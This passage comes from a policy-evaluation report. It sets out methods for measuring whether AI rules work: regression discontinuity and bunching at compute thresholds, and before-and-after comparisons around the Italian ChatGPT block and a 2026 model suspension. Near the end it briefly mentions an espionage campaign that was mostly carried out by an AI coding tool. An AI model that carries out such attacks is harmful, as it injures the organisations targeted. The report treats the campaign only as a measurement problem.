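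These percentages are judgements, and the researcher should write them down before she sees the documents. She should also be careful with testimony, because a policy officer may credit the law to please regulators, and an executive who opposes regulation may insist that the company would have done everything anyway. Interviews with engineers who had no part in the public debate would help, especially if their accounts agree with messages written at the time.

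Access to evidence would be the main obstacle, because companies have little reason to hand over internal messages and the incident reports they file are confidential. SB 53 creates some sources by requiring large developers to send summaries of their risk assessments to the state and by protecting employees who report dangers. State officials could see more of this material than an academic could, and the attorney general might obtain internal records in an enforcement case. But such a case would probably involve a company suspected of breaking the law, so its records would be a poor guide to how the law affected other companies.

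Even with full access, process tracing can show that the law changed a decision without showing that the change prevented any harm. A researcher who documents the three-week delay still has to learn the assessment's results and whether the company changed the model because of them. Public documents can help with the second question, because large developers must review their safety frameworks every year. By early 2027, outsiders should be able to compare two dated versions from each company and ask its staff to explain every change.

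## Evaluating compute thresholds

The EU AI Act and the three American state laws each use a threshold for training computation to determine whom they regulate. Two models can differ by a few percent in computation and fall on opposite sides of a threshold, which evaluators can use in two ways. Regression discontinuity compares models just above the threshold with models just below it, and it works only if developers did not choose which side their models fell on. Bunching analysis looks for evidence that developers did choose a side.

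### Just above and just below

The psychologists Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell introduced regression discontinuity in 1960 with a study of American students who had narrowly won or missed a merit award based on a test score. Students one point apart are much alike, so the award probably caused any jump in later results at the cut-off.

For an AI rule, let x be a model's training computation, c the threshold and Y an outcome, such as the share of dangerous requests the model helps with. Then

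Effect at c = (average Y as x approaches c from above) − (average Y as x approaches c from below)

Few models sit exactly at the line, so researchers fit a trend on each side and extend both trends to the threshold. Here are four invented models near the EU's line of 10^25 FLOP:

| Training computation (10^24 FLOP) | Dangerous requests the model helps with |
|---|---|
| 6 | 14% |
| 8 | 12% |
| 12 | 7% |
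| 14 | 5% |

The two smaller models average 13% and the two larger ones 6%, a difference of 7 percentage points. But within each pair, the rate falls by 1 point for every extra 10^24 FLOP. Extending the smaller models' trend up to the threshold gives 10%, and extending the larger models' trend down to it gives 9%, so the EU's duties reduce the rate by an estimated 1 point.

Whether a model has the legal duties does not depend only on the compute threshold. A developer can contest the classification of a model above it, and the European Commission may also designate other models (European Commission, 2025). Researchers account for these exceptions by dividing the jump in the outcome at the threshold by the jump in the share of models that have the duties. If that share rises from 10% to 80% and the rate of dangerous help falls by 2.1 percentage points, the duties reduce the rate by 3 percentage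 points (2.1 / 0.7) among models that have the duties only if they are above the threshold.

Developers can decide how much computation to use, whereas students cannot decide to score one point above an exam cut-off. The Commission's guidelines, as PPC Land reported, state that training a large model "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources". Developers must therefore notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Companies that can predict this can also keep the model below the threshold.

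Suppose the duties that apply above 10^25 FLOP have no effect on safety. Careful developers make models that help with 5% of dangerous requests, and careless developers make models that help with 15%. Without the threshold, there would be five models of each kind just below 10^25 FLOP and five of each just above, so both groups would average 10%. If three careless developers above the threshold shrink their training runs slightly to avoid the duties, the average rises to 11.2% below it and falls to 7.9% above it. An evaluator comparing the two groups could mistake this difference of 3.3 percentage points for an effect of the duties.

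California's threshold suits the method even less. SB 53 imposes many of its duties on companies, so a researcher would have to compare companies by their largest training run. Few companies have done a training run above 10^26 FLOP, and some of them have probably gone far above it.

### French firms with 49 employees

Economists have learned the most about how firms avoid thresholds from French labour law. A French firm with 50 or more employees has to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. In 2012 France had 1,600 firms with 49 employees and 600 with 50, according to an employers' lobby quoted in Canadian HR Reporter's *Weary French employers square up as Hollande takes on '50th worker' reform*.

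To measure the response, a researcher has to estimate how many firms of each size there would be without the law. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used the fact that firm sizes usually follow a power law:

Number of firms with n employees = A × n^(−β)

This is a straight line on logarithmic axes. If β is 2, there should be 4% fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49, but the lobby's figures show 62% fewer.

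For other kinds of data, researchers sort the units into bins by size, leave out the bins near the threshold, fit a smooth curve to the rest and use it to fill in the missing part. They then calculate

Excess = sum of (observed − expected) over the bins just below the threshold

Gap = sum of (expected − observed) over the bins just above it

Suppose the curve predicts 1,000 French firms with 49 employees and 960 with 50, but the actual counts are 1,600 and 600. The excess at 49 is 600 firms, and the gap at 50 is 360. If every missing firm had stayed at 49, the other 240 firms in the excess should be missing from the sizes above 50. A total gap larger than the excess would mean that some firms had shrunk further or closed.

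The width of the gap also reveals how much the duties cost. A firm stays at 49 if

profit with 49 employees > profit at its best larger size − cost of the duties

A firm that would otherwise have 80 employees gives up much more by staying small than one that would have 52, so the larger the firms that stay small, the more the duties must cost. Garicano and colleagues used this reasoning, along with the shortage of firms at all larger sizes, to estimate that the burden was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. They estimated the total loss at 3.4% of French GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

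Many of the French firms that declared 49 employees had more. The spike at 49 appears in the workforce that firms declare on their tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, counted employees in payroll records, where errors carry heavy fines, and found no spike. The share of firms that under-reported their workforce rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold of 50 employees. More firms with 50 employees under-reported by exactly one, more with 51 by exactly two, and so on, a pattern that honest mistakes would not produce.

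About 60% of firms that declared more than 49 employees had a works council, compared with 25% of those that didn't. A firm with 55 workers could apparently escape the duty by declaring 49, because outsiders rarely had another figure to check. Garicano and colleagues reported that their results held up when they considered evasion, but the payroll data still make their cost estimate doubtful, since it depends on firms having really stayed small.

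AI developers also measure their own size. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, describe two ways to do it, one based on hardware and one on the model. In their simplest forms these are

Computation = chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

Computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens (fragments of text), which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. At their peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second each, those chips could have done about 6.4 × 10^25 operations in 95 days. At a third of that speed, the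 total would be 2.1 × 10^25, and at a quarter, 1.6 × 10^25.

A regulator with access to a company's records could calculate the figure both ways. If the hardware method regularly gave more than 10^25 FLOP for models declared just below that threshold, the bunching would reflect what companies declared rather than how much compute they used, as in France.

### How many models there are to compare

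By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, had identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that might have been. It estimates the training compute of 25 of the 33, and only two of those exceed 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI puts the later Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26, the largest training run it knows of. These estimates contradict the Brookings article's statement that no current model reaches California's threshold.

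The number of models above the thresholds should now be much higher. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (range 10 to 80) and more than 200 by the start of 2030, counting all versions built on the same training run as one model. Forecasters in 2025 expected between 103 and 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028.

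Few of these models help an evaluator, because both methods depend on models close to the threshold. Suppose 40 models were trained with between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, and an evaluator sorts them into eight bins that each span a factor of about 1.8. Suppose also that without a threshold each bin would hold five models on average. The bin just below 10^25 runs from 5.6 × 10^24 to 10^25.

If a bin contains five models on average, the Poisson formula gives a 6.8% chance of nine or more and a 3.2% chance of ten or more. An evaluator who wants a false positive rate below 5% therefore needs to see at least ten models in the bin, twice the expected number. If avoidance raised the average to 7.5, the evaluator would detect it 22% of the time, and even if it doubled the average, only 54% of the time. If the expected number were ten times larger, a count about 26% above it would be enough.

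Counting the gap above the line as well as the excess below it helps a little. If three of the five models above the line moved below it, the split would be eight to two. Chance alone would put at least eight of ten models below the line 5.5% of the time, just over the usual 5% cutoff, so four of the five would have to move for the result to be statistically significant.

Regression discontinuity works no better with these numbers. With five models on each side of the threshold and a standard deviation of 5 points between models, the standard error is 3.2 points even before fitting a trend, so an effect of 1 or 2 points would be undetectable.

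### How uncertain estimates blur the line

These calculations assume that the evaluator knows how much computation each model used. Many developers no longer publish this, so Epoch AI estimates some figures from test scores. For models with known computation, its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold, but the estimate from its test scores was 1.5 × 10^25. Inflection-2.5 is on the list of 33 because Epoch AI assumed that it used at least as much computation as its weaker predecessor, which was reported at 10^25. Its developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's computation, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 by Epoch AI's estimate.

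Even estimates labelled "confident", the most reliable category in Epoch AI's wider database, can be off by up to a factor of three in either direction. If such an estimate is 1.5 × 10^25, the true value could be anywhere from 5 × 10^24 to 4.5 × 10^25.

An average error of a factor of 2.2 is wider than a whole bin in the example. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a model in the middle of the bin just below the threshold has a 23% chance of appearing in the correct bin and a 39% chance of appearing above the threshold. If five developers cut their training runs to stay just below 10^25 FLOP, on average only about one would appear in that bin, and about two would appear to be regulated.

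The Commission is better placed than outside researchers to see models on both sides of the threshold. It receives notifications about models above the threshold, and the Act requires most developers of smaller general-purpose models to record their training computation and show it to the Commission's AI Office on request.

### Why a model may lie below the line

Even a large excess of models just below the threshold does not prove that developers avoided it unless the evaluator can rule out other causes. Inflection announced its 10^25-FLOP model in November 2023, a month before European lawmakers reached their final agreement on the AI Act, so the model's compute matched the Act's threshold by coincidence.

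Developers can restructure training to reduce the total that counts. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) warned that thresholds could reward companies for gaming the number instead of reducing risk. Cohere makes AI models and would rather not have them regulated by size, but the French evidence supports its warning.

More efficient training methods can also keep a model below a threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI puts at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to new methods for the later stages of training, which could match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the initial training. OpenAI applied them to a smaller model because competitors were gaining on it and doing the same at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken too long. Transformer adds that companies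 were short of chips, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. Without these explanations, an evaluator might conclude that OpenAI was staying below 10^26 FLOP to avoid regulation.

Third, developers may spend computation at a different stage. Initial training, in which a model learns to predict text, once accounted for 90% to 99% of the total. Companies now put more computation into later training that teaches models to reason, and into letting models work longer on each question. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model probably built on it with less than 10% more training computation. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of hard science questions and 50% on a set of difficult mathematics problems, while o1-high scored 77% and 95%. Europe and California count later training towards their thresholds, but not the computation a model uses when people run it.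 A model can therefore become much more capable with little change in the computation that counts towards a threshold.

These explanations predict different patterns:

| Reason | Expected pattern | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | A cluster just below the line and a gap just above it | Whether the cluster appears after the rule and moves when the line moves |
| Cheaper training | Models of all sizes use less computation, with no cluster | Whether the same decline occurs far from any threshold |
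| More computation in later training or use | Capability rises faster than counted computation | Whether developers report more reasoning training or longer working time |

A model's release date can also mislead readers about a threshold's effect. A 2023 order by President Biden required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI puts above that threshold, came out the next month. xAI had to plan and do most of the training while the order was still in force, so the timing doesn't show that the revocation led to the model.

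### Chips built to a limit

Computer chips are a much clearer case of a company designing a product to stay below a regulatory threshold. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 exchanged data at exactly 600. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second.

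A year later the government dropped the data-exchange test and limited computing performance directly, which also covered the A800. Nvidia then designed the H20. It scores 2,368 on the government's scale, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The limit for a chip of its type was 2,400.

An evaluator can interpret the A800 without a fitted curve, because the A100 shows what the chip would have been without the rule, and the two differ in the feature the rule restricted. When the limit changed, Nvidia reduced a different feature instead. The chips' specifications are also public, while evaluators often have to guess how much computation an AI developer used for training.

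Nvidia's H20 chip also shows why a company's response to a threshold is weak evidence about safety. The H20 has far less computing power than Nvidia's H100, which makes it a poor chip for training large models, but its memory is larger and faster, which helps when running a finished model. The rule clearly changed what Nvidia built, but whether it reduced the danger depends on how much of the danger comes from training models and how much from running them.

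Avoiding a compute threshold could increase risk. Suppose a developer planning a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP uses 18% less computation, 9.8 × 10^24, to stay below a threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, so the reduction equals less than seven weeks of growth. The model would be nearly as capable as planned, but its developer would avoid the duties to assess its risks and report serious incidents. An evaluator who finds models bunched just below the threshold should therefore test them, or count their incidents, before calling the threshold a success.

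A sound discontinuity estimate could show that the duties made models safer, but only for models near the threshold. Grok 4 was trained with about 50 times the European threshold. The duties may change little for the largest developers if they already test more than the Act requires, or they may matter more for models with more dangerous abilities. Comparing models at 9 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP cannot show which is true.

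### Raising the European threshold

The EU has not changed its compute threshold, even as training runs have grown. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that by July 2025 France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. It listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change.

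The disagreement is about the threshold's purpose. Erben and colleagues think thresholds work best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models. For that purpose, the threshold has to rise as the frontier advances, or the AI Office will spend its time on dozens of ordinary models. But better methods also make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2023. If the concern is whether a model can help someone build a weapon, the case for raising the threshold is much weaker, and one could argue for lowering it. Companies also need to know which rules will apply to a model before they spend months training it, and frequent changes make that harder.

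Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would exempt 23 of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a figure, all but Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. Both of the listed models from Mistral, the leading French developer, would be exempt. The Commission could still designate some of the exempted models individually.

For an evaluator, a higher line would be more informative than the present one. Models between the old and new thresholds would lose their duties on a known date, while larger models kept them. Suppose developers publish a risk assessment for 80% of new models in the middle group before the change and 50% after it, and for 90% and then 85% of larger models. The estimated effect of removing the duties is

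(50 − 80) − (85 − 90) = −25 percentage points

This comparison relies on parallel trends, which is a strong assumption when the larger models also change fastest. It also measures the effect of removing a rule, which may differ from the effect of introducing it. A company that has hired a testing team and written its procedures may keep them, so a small decline would not prove that the duties had achieved nothing.

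Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would also provide a better test of whether developers limit training compute to avoid the law. If they had been keeping models just below 10^25 FLOP for that reason, that group of models should disappear and a new one might form below 10^26. If the group stayed where it was, something else caused it, such as the size of a common type of computing cluster. Evaluators would need to choose the dates they compare carefully, because developers have known since 2025 that the threshold might rise. Some may already have trained models slightly above 10^25 because they expected the duties to lapse soon. Others risked less by crossing it before August 2026, when enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

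## Evaluating bans and suspensions of access to a model

Few events in AI policy offer as good a chance to measure cause and effect as two interruptions of access to AI models. Italy's data protection authority cut off ChatGPT in March 2023, and the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Access returned within three to four weeks each time, and users had no warning, whereas companies had years to prepare for Europe's compute threshold.

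When a restriction comes as a surprise, people can't change their behavior in anticipation of it. Many users of AI also leave a public record of their work every day, so researchers can compare the days just before the restriction with the days just after it, when little else has changed. The end of the restriction provides another test, because if losing a model reduces people's output, getting it back should raise it again.

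### Switching access off and on

Let L be the effect of losing access and δ, as before, the error from trends that are not parallel. The affected group's change relative to the comparison group is then:

Relative change when access ends = L + δ₁

Relative change when access returns = −L + δ₂

Half the difference between these two changes is

L + (δ₁ − δ₂) / 2

If the groups drift apart at a steady rate, the drift when the block starts (δ₁) equals the drift when it ends (δ₂), and the errors cancel. Suppose losing a model causes programmers to make 5 fewer code changes each week, and their output would have fallen by 3 in each period relative to programmers elsewhere even without the block. Their relative output then falls by 8 when the block starts and rises by only 2 when it ends. Measuring only the start would give a loss of 8, but half the difference between the two changes, (−8 − 2) /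 2, gives the correct effect of −5.

The calculation fails if lifting the restriction does not restore the old situation. Users may have learned to work with another tool by then, or the model may return with new limits. The end of a restriction is also rarely as surprising as its start, since the company and the government usually negotiate it.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily limit its processing of the personal data of people in Italy. In response, OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses from ChatGPT the next day. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and letting people object to the use of their data for training, according to Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*.

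Researchers used data from GitHub, a website where people store and share code, to measure the effect on programmers. Kreitmeir and Raschky published a first analysis, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), within three weeks of the block. They replaced it a year later with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). Bonabi, Bana and colleagues then followed more developers for longer in *Beyond Code* (2025).

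| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | About 8,200 | 36,358 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Main period | Two working days before and two after | Four working days before and four after | Eight weeks before, four during, four after |
| Main measure | Whether a developer published a release that day | Whether a developer did any productive work that day | Number of contributions per week |
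| Effect of the block | About −50% for two days, then none | None overall; about +8% for less experienced developers | −6.4% overall; −15.2% for novices |

The 50% figure concerns releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download. On an average day, 2.4% of the developers who listed an employer or other organisation published a release. The block lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points on the first two working days. The sample contained roughly 960 such developers in Italy, so the estimate means about 12 fewer of them published a release each day.

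Kreitmeir and Raschky tested four measures of output in two groups of developers over two periods. Only one of the 16 results, the fall in releases, was statistically significant. If the block had no effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 56% chance of at least one significant result.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that Italians looked for ways around the block. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point index. Over that week, about 9% more people used hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that developers lost two days finding a workaround and then returned to normal. If so, their estimate mainly measures the work lost to evading the block, and we can learn little from it about how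 much ChatGPT helps.

In the 2024 version, Kreitmeir and Raschky no longer reported releases separately. They found no significant effect on overall output, but developers who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later seemed to do better without ChatGPT. They attributed this to ChatGPT often producing faulty code, which inexperienced developers struggled to recognise and correct.

The tables in that version cast doubt on the finding of no overall effect. The main model lets Italy and the comparison countries each follow a straight-line trend, which it has to estimate from eight days of data. Without the trends, overall output rises by a statistically significant 5%.

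The evidence that the quality of less experienced developers' work improved is also weaker than it looks. It relies on the share of their pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that the project accepted, or "merged". This share averaged only 2.6% because days when a developer had no pull request counted as zero. The share of days when they had anything merged was almost identical, and the block's estimated effect on both was 1.2 percentage points. The measure therefore mostly reflects how often developers finished work rather than how good it was.

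Kreitmeir and Raschky also ran the analysis as if the block had started a week earlier. They found a significant 0.7-point drop in the merge measure, larger than the 0.45-point rise they found for the real block. Italian developers may simply have had a poor week just before the block and recovered in the next one.

### Why the studies disagree

Bonabi and colleagues counted new projects, saved changes to code and pull requests. They found that these contributions fell by 6.4% during the block (95% interval, 2.3% to 10.5%) and then returned to within 1% of their earlier level. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall fall in the first week of the block, and the length of their study cannot explain the disagreement. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days were too short to show the effects of losing ChatGPT, but their own estimate for that same week is a fall of 7.9%, the largest of the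 four weeks.

The choice of outcome may explain more of the disagreement between the two studies. Suppose nine developers each go from one contribution a week to two, while a tenth goes from 50 to 35. The total falls about 10%, from 59 to 53, even though nine of the ten developers became more active. Bonabi and colleagues model the number of contributions, so the busiest developers heavily influence their results. Kreitmeir and Raschky's main measure records only whether someone was active on a given day. The two findings could therefore both be correct for the same developers.

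The two studies also separated beginners from experts at different levels of experience. Kreitmeir and Raschky's "less experienced" developers make up about half their sample, and some had used GitHub for six years. Bonabi and colleagues' novices are the newest quarter of their sample. This difference alone cannot explain why the studies' estimates have opposite signs, because Bonabi and colleagues found no significant effect on productivity in the middle half of their sample either.

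The comparison countries differ too, though Kreitmeir and Raschky got similar results when they left out each of theirs in turn. The two teams also disagree about whether Italians could use another chatbot. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude were still accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues date the chatbots' European launches to July 2023 and May 2024. If those dates are right, Italians lost access to the only general-purpose chatbot of its kind. Developers could still use GitHub Copilot, which completes code.

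The intervals around all of these estimates are too narrow, because only one country lost access. The researchers treat each developer as separate evidence when they calculate standard errors, which ignores anything that affected all of Italy at once, such as a holiday. The largest falls in Bonabi and colleagues' data came in the week before Easter and in the week of Italy's Liberation Day, Tuesday 25 April. They adjust for the number of working days but not for people who also took the Monday off. A permutation test is the usual remedy, but with three countries its p-value could not be lower than 1/3.

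The second switch helps here. Averaging Bonabi and colleagues' weekly estimates over four-week periods gives these figures for Italian developers' productivity relative to the comparison group, with the week before the block set to 100:

| Period in 2023 | Relative productivity | Change from the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February – 3 March | 104.2 | – |
| 4 – 31 March | 99.3 | −4.7% |
| 1 – 28 April (block) | 95.3 | −4.0% |
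| 29 April – 26 May | 100.8 | +5.8% |

Productivity fell more in March, when ChatGPT was still available, than in April. The first three rows alone could therefore reflect a decline that was already under way, but a steady trend cannot explain why productivity rose again when ChatGPT came back. Half the difference between the last two changes gives an estimated loss of about 5% from losing access. The evidence is weak because each weekly estimate has a standard error of about 4%, but it supports a small loss of output better than a 50% fall or a general improvement.

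Bonabi and colleagues' result for knowledge sharing passes this test less well. They report that access to ChatGPT led developers to review each other's code, report problems or join discussions 9.6% more often. But these activities did not fall significantly during the block. They rose above their earlier level only after it ended, most of all in the third week. The researchers suggest that developers used the time ChatGPT saved them to help others. However, developers also had ChatGPT before the block, so its return alone does not explain why they shared more than in February and March.

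### A fall in share prices that did not reverse

Bertomeu and colleagues compared the share prices of 228 Italian companies with those of 228 similar companies elsewhere in Europe during Italy's block of ChatGPT. Shares in the Italian industries whose work ChatGPT could most easily do or assist, such as information and professional services, lost about 9% relative to the comparison companies. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly.

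A month without ChatGPT can hardly have caused a loss that large directly. If a company's value is the sum of its future profits, discounted at 8% a year, one month's profit is about 0.7% of that value (8% / 12). So even a company that earned nothing in April should have lost less than 1% of its value. Investors must have expected lasting restrictions on AI in Italy, or something else must have hurt these companies.

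Share prices did not recover noticeably in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the episode damaged confidence in these companies' long-run prospects, perhaps because of uncertainty about privacy rules. That is possible, but a separate shock to those industries would also have kept prices down after ChatGPT returned. The researchers tried to rule out one such shock, growing concern about AI across the European Union. Regulators in France, Spain and Germany announced investigations of ChatGPT in April, which could have lowered prices in the comparison group too. The researchers found similar results when they used only British companies for comparison.

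Their study of financial analysts has a better comparison. For each Italian company, they compared analysts based in Italy with analysts elsewhere who covered the same company, so news about the company affected both groups. During the block, the chance that the Italian group issued any forecast in a month fell by about 11 percentage points relative to the foreign group. Italian holidays could explain part of this drop, and an estimate for the months after April would help rule them out.

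### The suspension of Fable 5

The American directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 is the same model with some safeguards removed, and that only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure operators had access to it. The government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis.

Anthropic could not carry out the order as written, which would have cut off foreign users but not Americans, so it had to switch Fable 5 off for everyone. Researchers therefore cannot compare users who lost the model with users who kept it, two groups that would both have contained people who had chosen it. The alternative is to compare people who had used Fable 5 with people who had not, but early adopters of a new model may be unusual.

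*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used this alternative. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can add a line to a developer's work naming the model that helped. Hua found 297 developers who named Fable 5 during its first three days on GitHub, and 8,908 who named an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, but never Fable 5. The two groups had looked similar before the release. Projects had merged 92.7% of the first group's pull requests within seven days, compared with 91.5% for a sample of the second group.

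| Phase in 2026 | Dates | Share of the Fable 5 group's pull requests that named Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | 26 May – 9 June | None |
| Available | 9 – 12 June | 82% |
| Suspended | 15 – 30 June | 1% |
| Restored | 2 – 15 July | 27% |

Hua left out the weekend after the order and the day access returned, because work submitted then could contain code written earlier. The outcome was whether a project merged a pull request within seven days. A regression adjusted for each developer's usual merge rate and for anything that affected both groups on the same day. The effect of access is

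(β₁ + β₃) / 2

where β₁ is how much higher the Fable 5 group's relative merge rate was in the first three days than during the suspension, and β₃ is the same difference for July. Apart from the sign, this is the calculation for switching access off and on described above.

Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 4.3. Developers did not use the model for everything, so Hua also divided the estimate by 54 percentage points, the average difference in use between the phases. This gives an effect of 2.7 points for each pull request that used Fable 5, with an interval from −2.6 to 8.0.

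As a placebo test, Hua compared the weeks before the release with the suspension period. Nobody had Fable 5 in either period, so the difference should be close to zero. It was −2.6 points (−6.2 to 1.1), which could be due to chance but is larger than the estimated effect. A real effect of one or two points would therefore be hard to distinguish from ordinary drift between the groups.

Hua's figures imply that the merge rate fell by about 0.7 points when Fable 5 was suspended and rose by about 2.2 when it returned. If the model had caused both changes, the fall should have been about three times as large as the rise, because developers used Fable 5 for 82% of their pull requests before the suspension and only 27% after it returned. The intervals are too wide for this to be strong evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that the model affected the merge rate.

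### What could have hidden an effect

Hua points out that a confounder would have to affect only the Fable 5 group, start around 12 June and end around 1 July. This rules out many other explanations. For example, if Opus 4.8 had slowed down because thousands of people moved to it, the comparison group would have been affected too.

July is the weaker half of the design because other factors may have reduced use of Fable 5. Anthropic released another model, Sonnet 5, on 30 June, just before the American holiday on 4 July. Until 7 July, subscribers could use at most half their weekly allowance on Fable 5, so they may have saved it for particular tasks. The first phase has the opposite problem. It lasted only three days, when people were trying a new model and used it for far more of their work than they did later.

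The merge rate also had little room to rise. More than nine in ten pull requests were merged before Fable 5 existed, and in a sample of 2,019, 95% had been merged by the developer who wrote them. A merge therefore shows that developers were satisfied with their own work, but not that the work was better or took less time. Hua also checked whether pull requests were merged within an hour, a rate with more room to rise, and found no change, but the interval ran from −5.8 to 5.8 points.

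More seriously, the suspension changed which work Hua could see. During the three days of access, 16.5% of the Fable 5 group's pull requests carried a line naming Claude, but only 6.7% did during the suspension. Suppose half of a developer's tasks are hard, and projects merge 90% of the hard ones and 96% of the easy ones when the developer uses Fable 5, an average of 93%. If the developer gives the hard tasks to another company's model during the suspension, only the easy ones remain in the data. The measured merge rate then rises to 96%, even if losing Fable 5 made the hard tasks more likely to fail.

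Hua checked for this by repeating the analysis on every pull request the developers opened, whether or not it named a model, and estimated an effect of 0.5 points (−2.3 to 3.3). But Fable 5 had contributed to only 14% of that work in June and 2% in July, so this analysis could have detected only a very large effect. When Hua gave each developer equal weight in the same data, the estimate was 3.6 points (0.1 to 7.1), the only statistically significant result among the many variations.

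The developers did not slow down, either. They opened 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. These figures have no reliable comparison, because Hua selected the other group in a way that made its activity decline over the period.

The suspension probably had little effect on these developers' output, at least of finished code. Most of the Fable 5 group moved to Opus 4.8, which scored 69% on a software engineering test, compared with 80% for Fable 5. The small loss in Italy is consistent with this, because Italian developers who obeyed the block lost ChatGPT altogether.

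### Measuring the harm a restriction was meant to prevent

Because these studies measured code, forecasts and share prices rather than cyberattacks, misuse or privacy violations, they provide no evidence about whether a restriction made anyone safer. They can help estimate the losses it caused.

Italy's order was meant to protect privacy, and the most direct evidence of its effect is what OpenAI changed to get the service back. OpenAI added the age checks and the right to object within a month of the order, which threatened fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide sales, so the order probably caused them. Comparing Italy with France would miss this effect, because OpenAI gave the new rights to people across Europe.

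The American directive responded to fears about hacking. Comparing countries works for productivity because a programmer's output appears where the programmer is, but it works less well for hacking because an attacker and a victim can be in different countries. Italy's block did not stop someone in another country from using ChatGPT to write fraudulent emails in Italian. A researcher who compared fraud in Italy and France would be comparing two groups of victims whose attackers could mostly still use the model.

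Attacks also take time to appear in the data. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, most of which was carried out by Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and disclosed it in November. Suppose victims take 60 days on average to discover an attack, with exponentially distributed delays. They would discover only about 14% of the attacks launched during a 19-day suspension before it ended. A chart of attacks by discovery date would therefore show very little of the suspension's effect, and researchers would need to know when each attack began.

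They would also need a lot of attacks. Suppose a restriction reduces attacks by a fraction f, and a researcher compares two equally long periods with about n attacks in each. The expected difference is f × n, and chance alone makes the difference vary by about √(2n). To detect the effect 80% of the time at the usual 5% level, the expected difference has to be about 2.8 times as large as that variation, which gives

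n ≈ 2 × 2.8² / f² ≈ 16 / f²

| Reduction in attacks | Attacks needed in each period | Length of each period at 20 attacks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63 | 3 days |
| 20% | 392 | 20 days |
| 10% | 1,568 | 78 days |
| 5% | 6,272 | 314 days |

With complete records of 20 attacks a day, researchers could detect a fall of about a fifth during a 19-day suspension. The true reduction would probably be much smaller. If attackers used Fable 5 in 5% of attacks and could have carried out half of those just as well without it, attacks would fall by 2.5%. To detect that, the suspension and the period it is compared with would each have to last more than three years.

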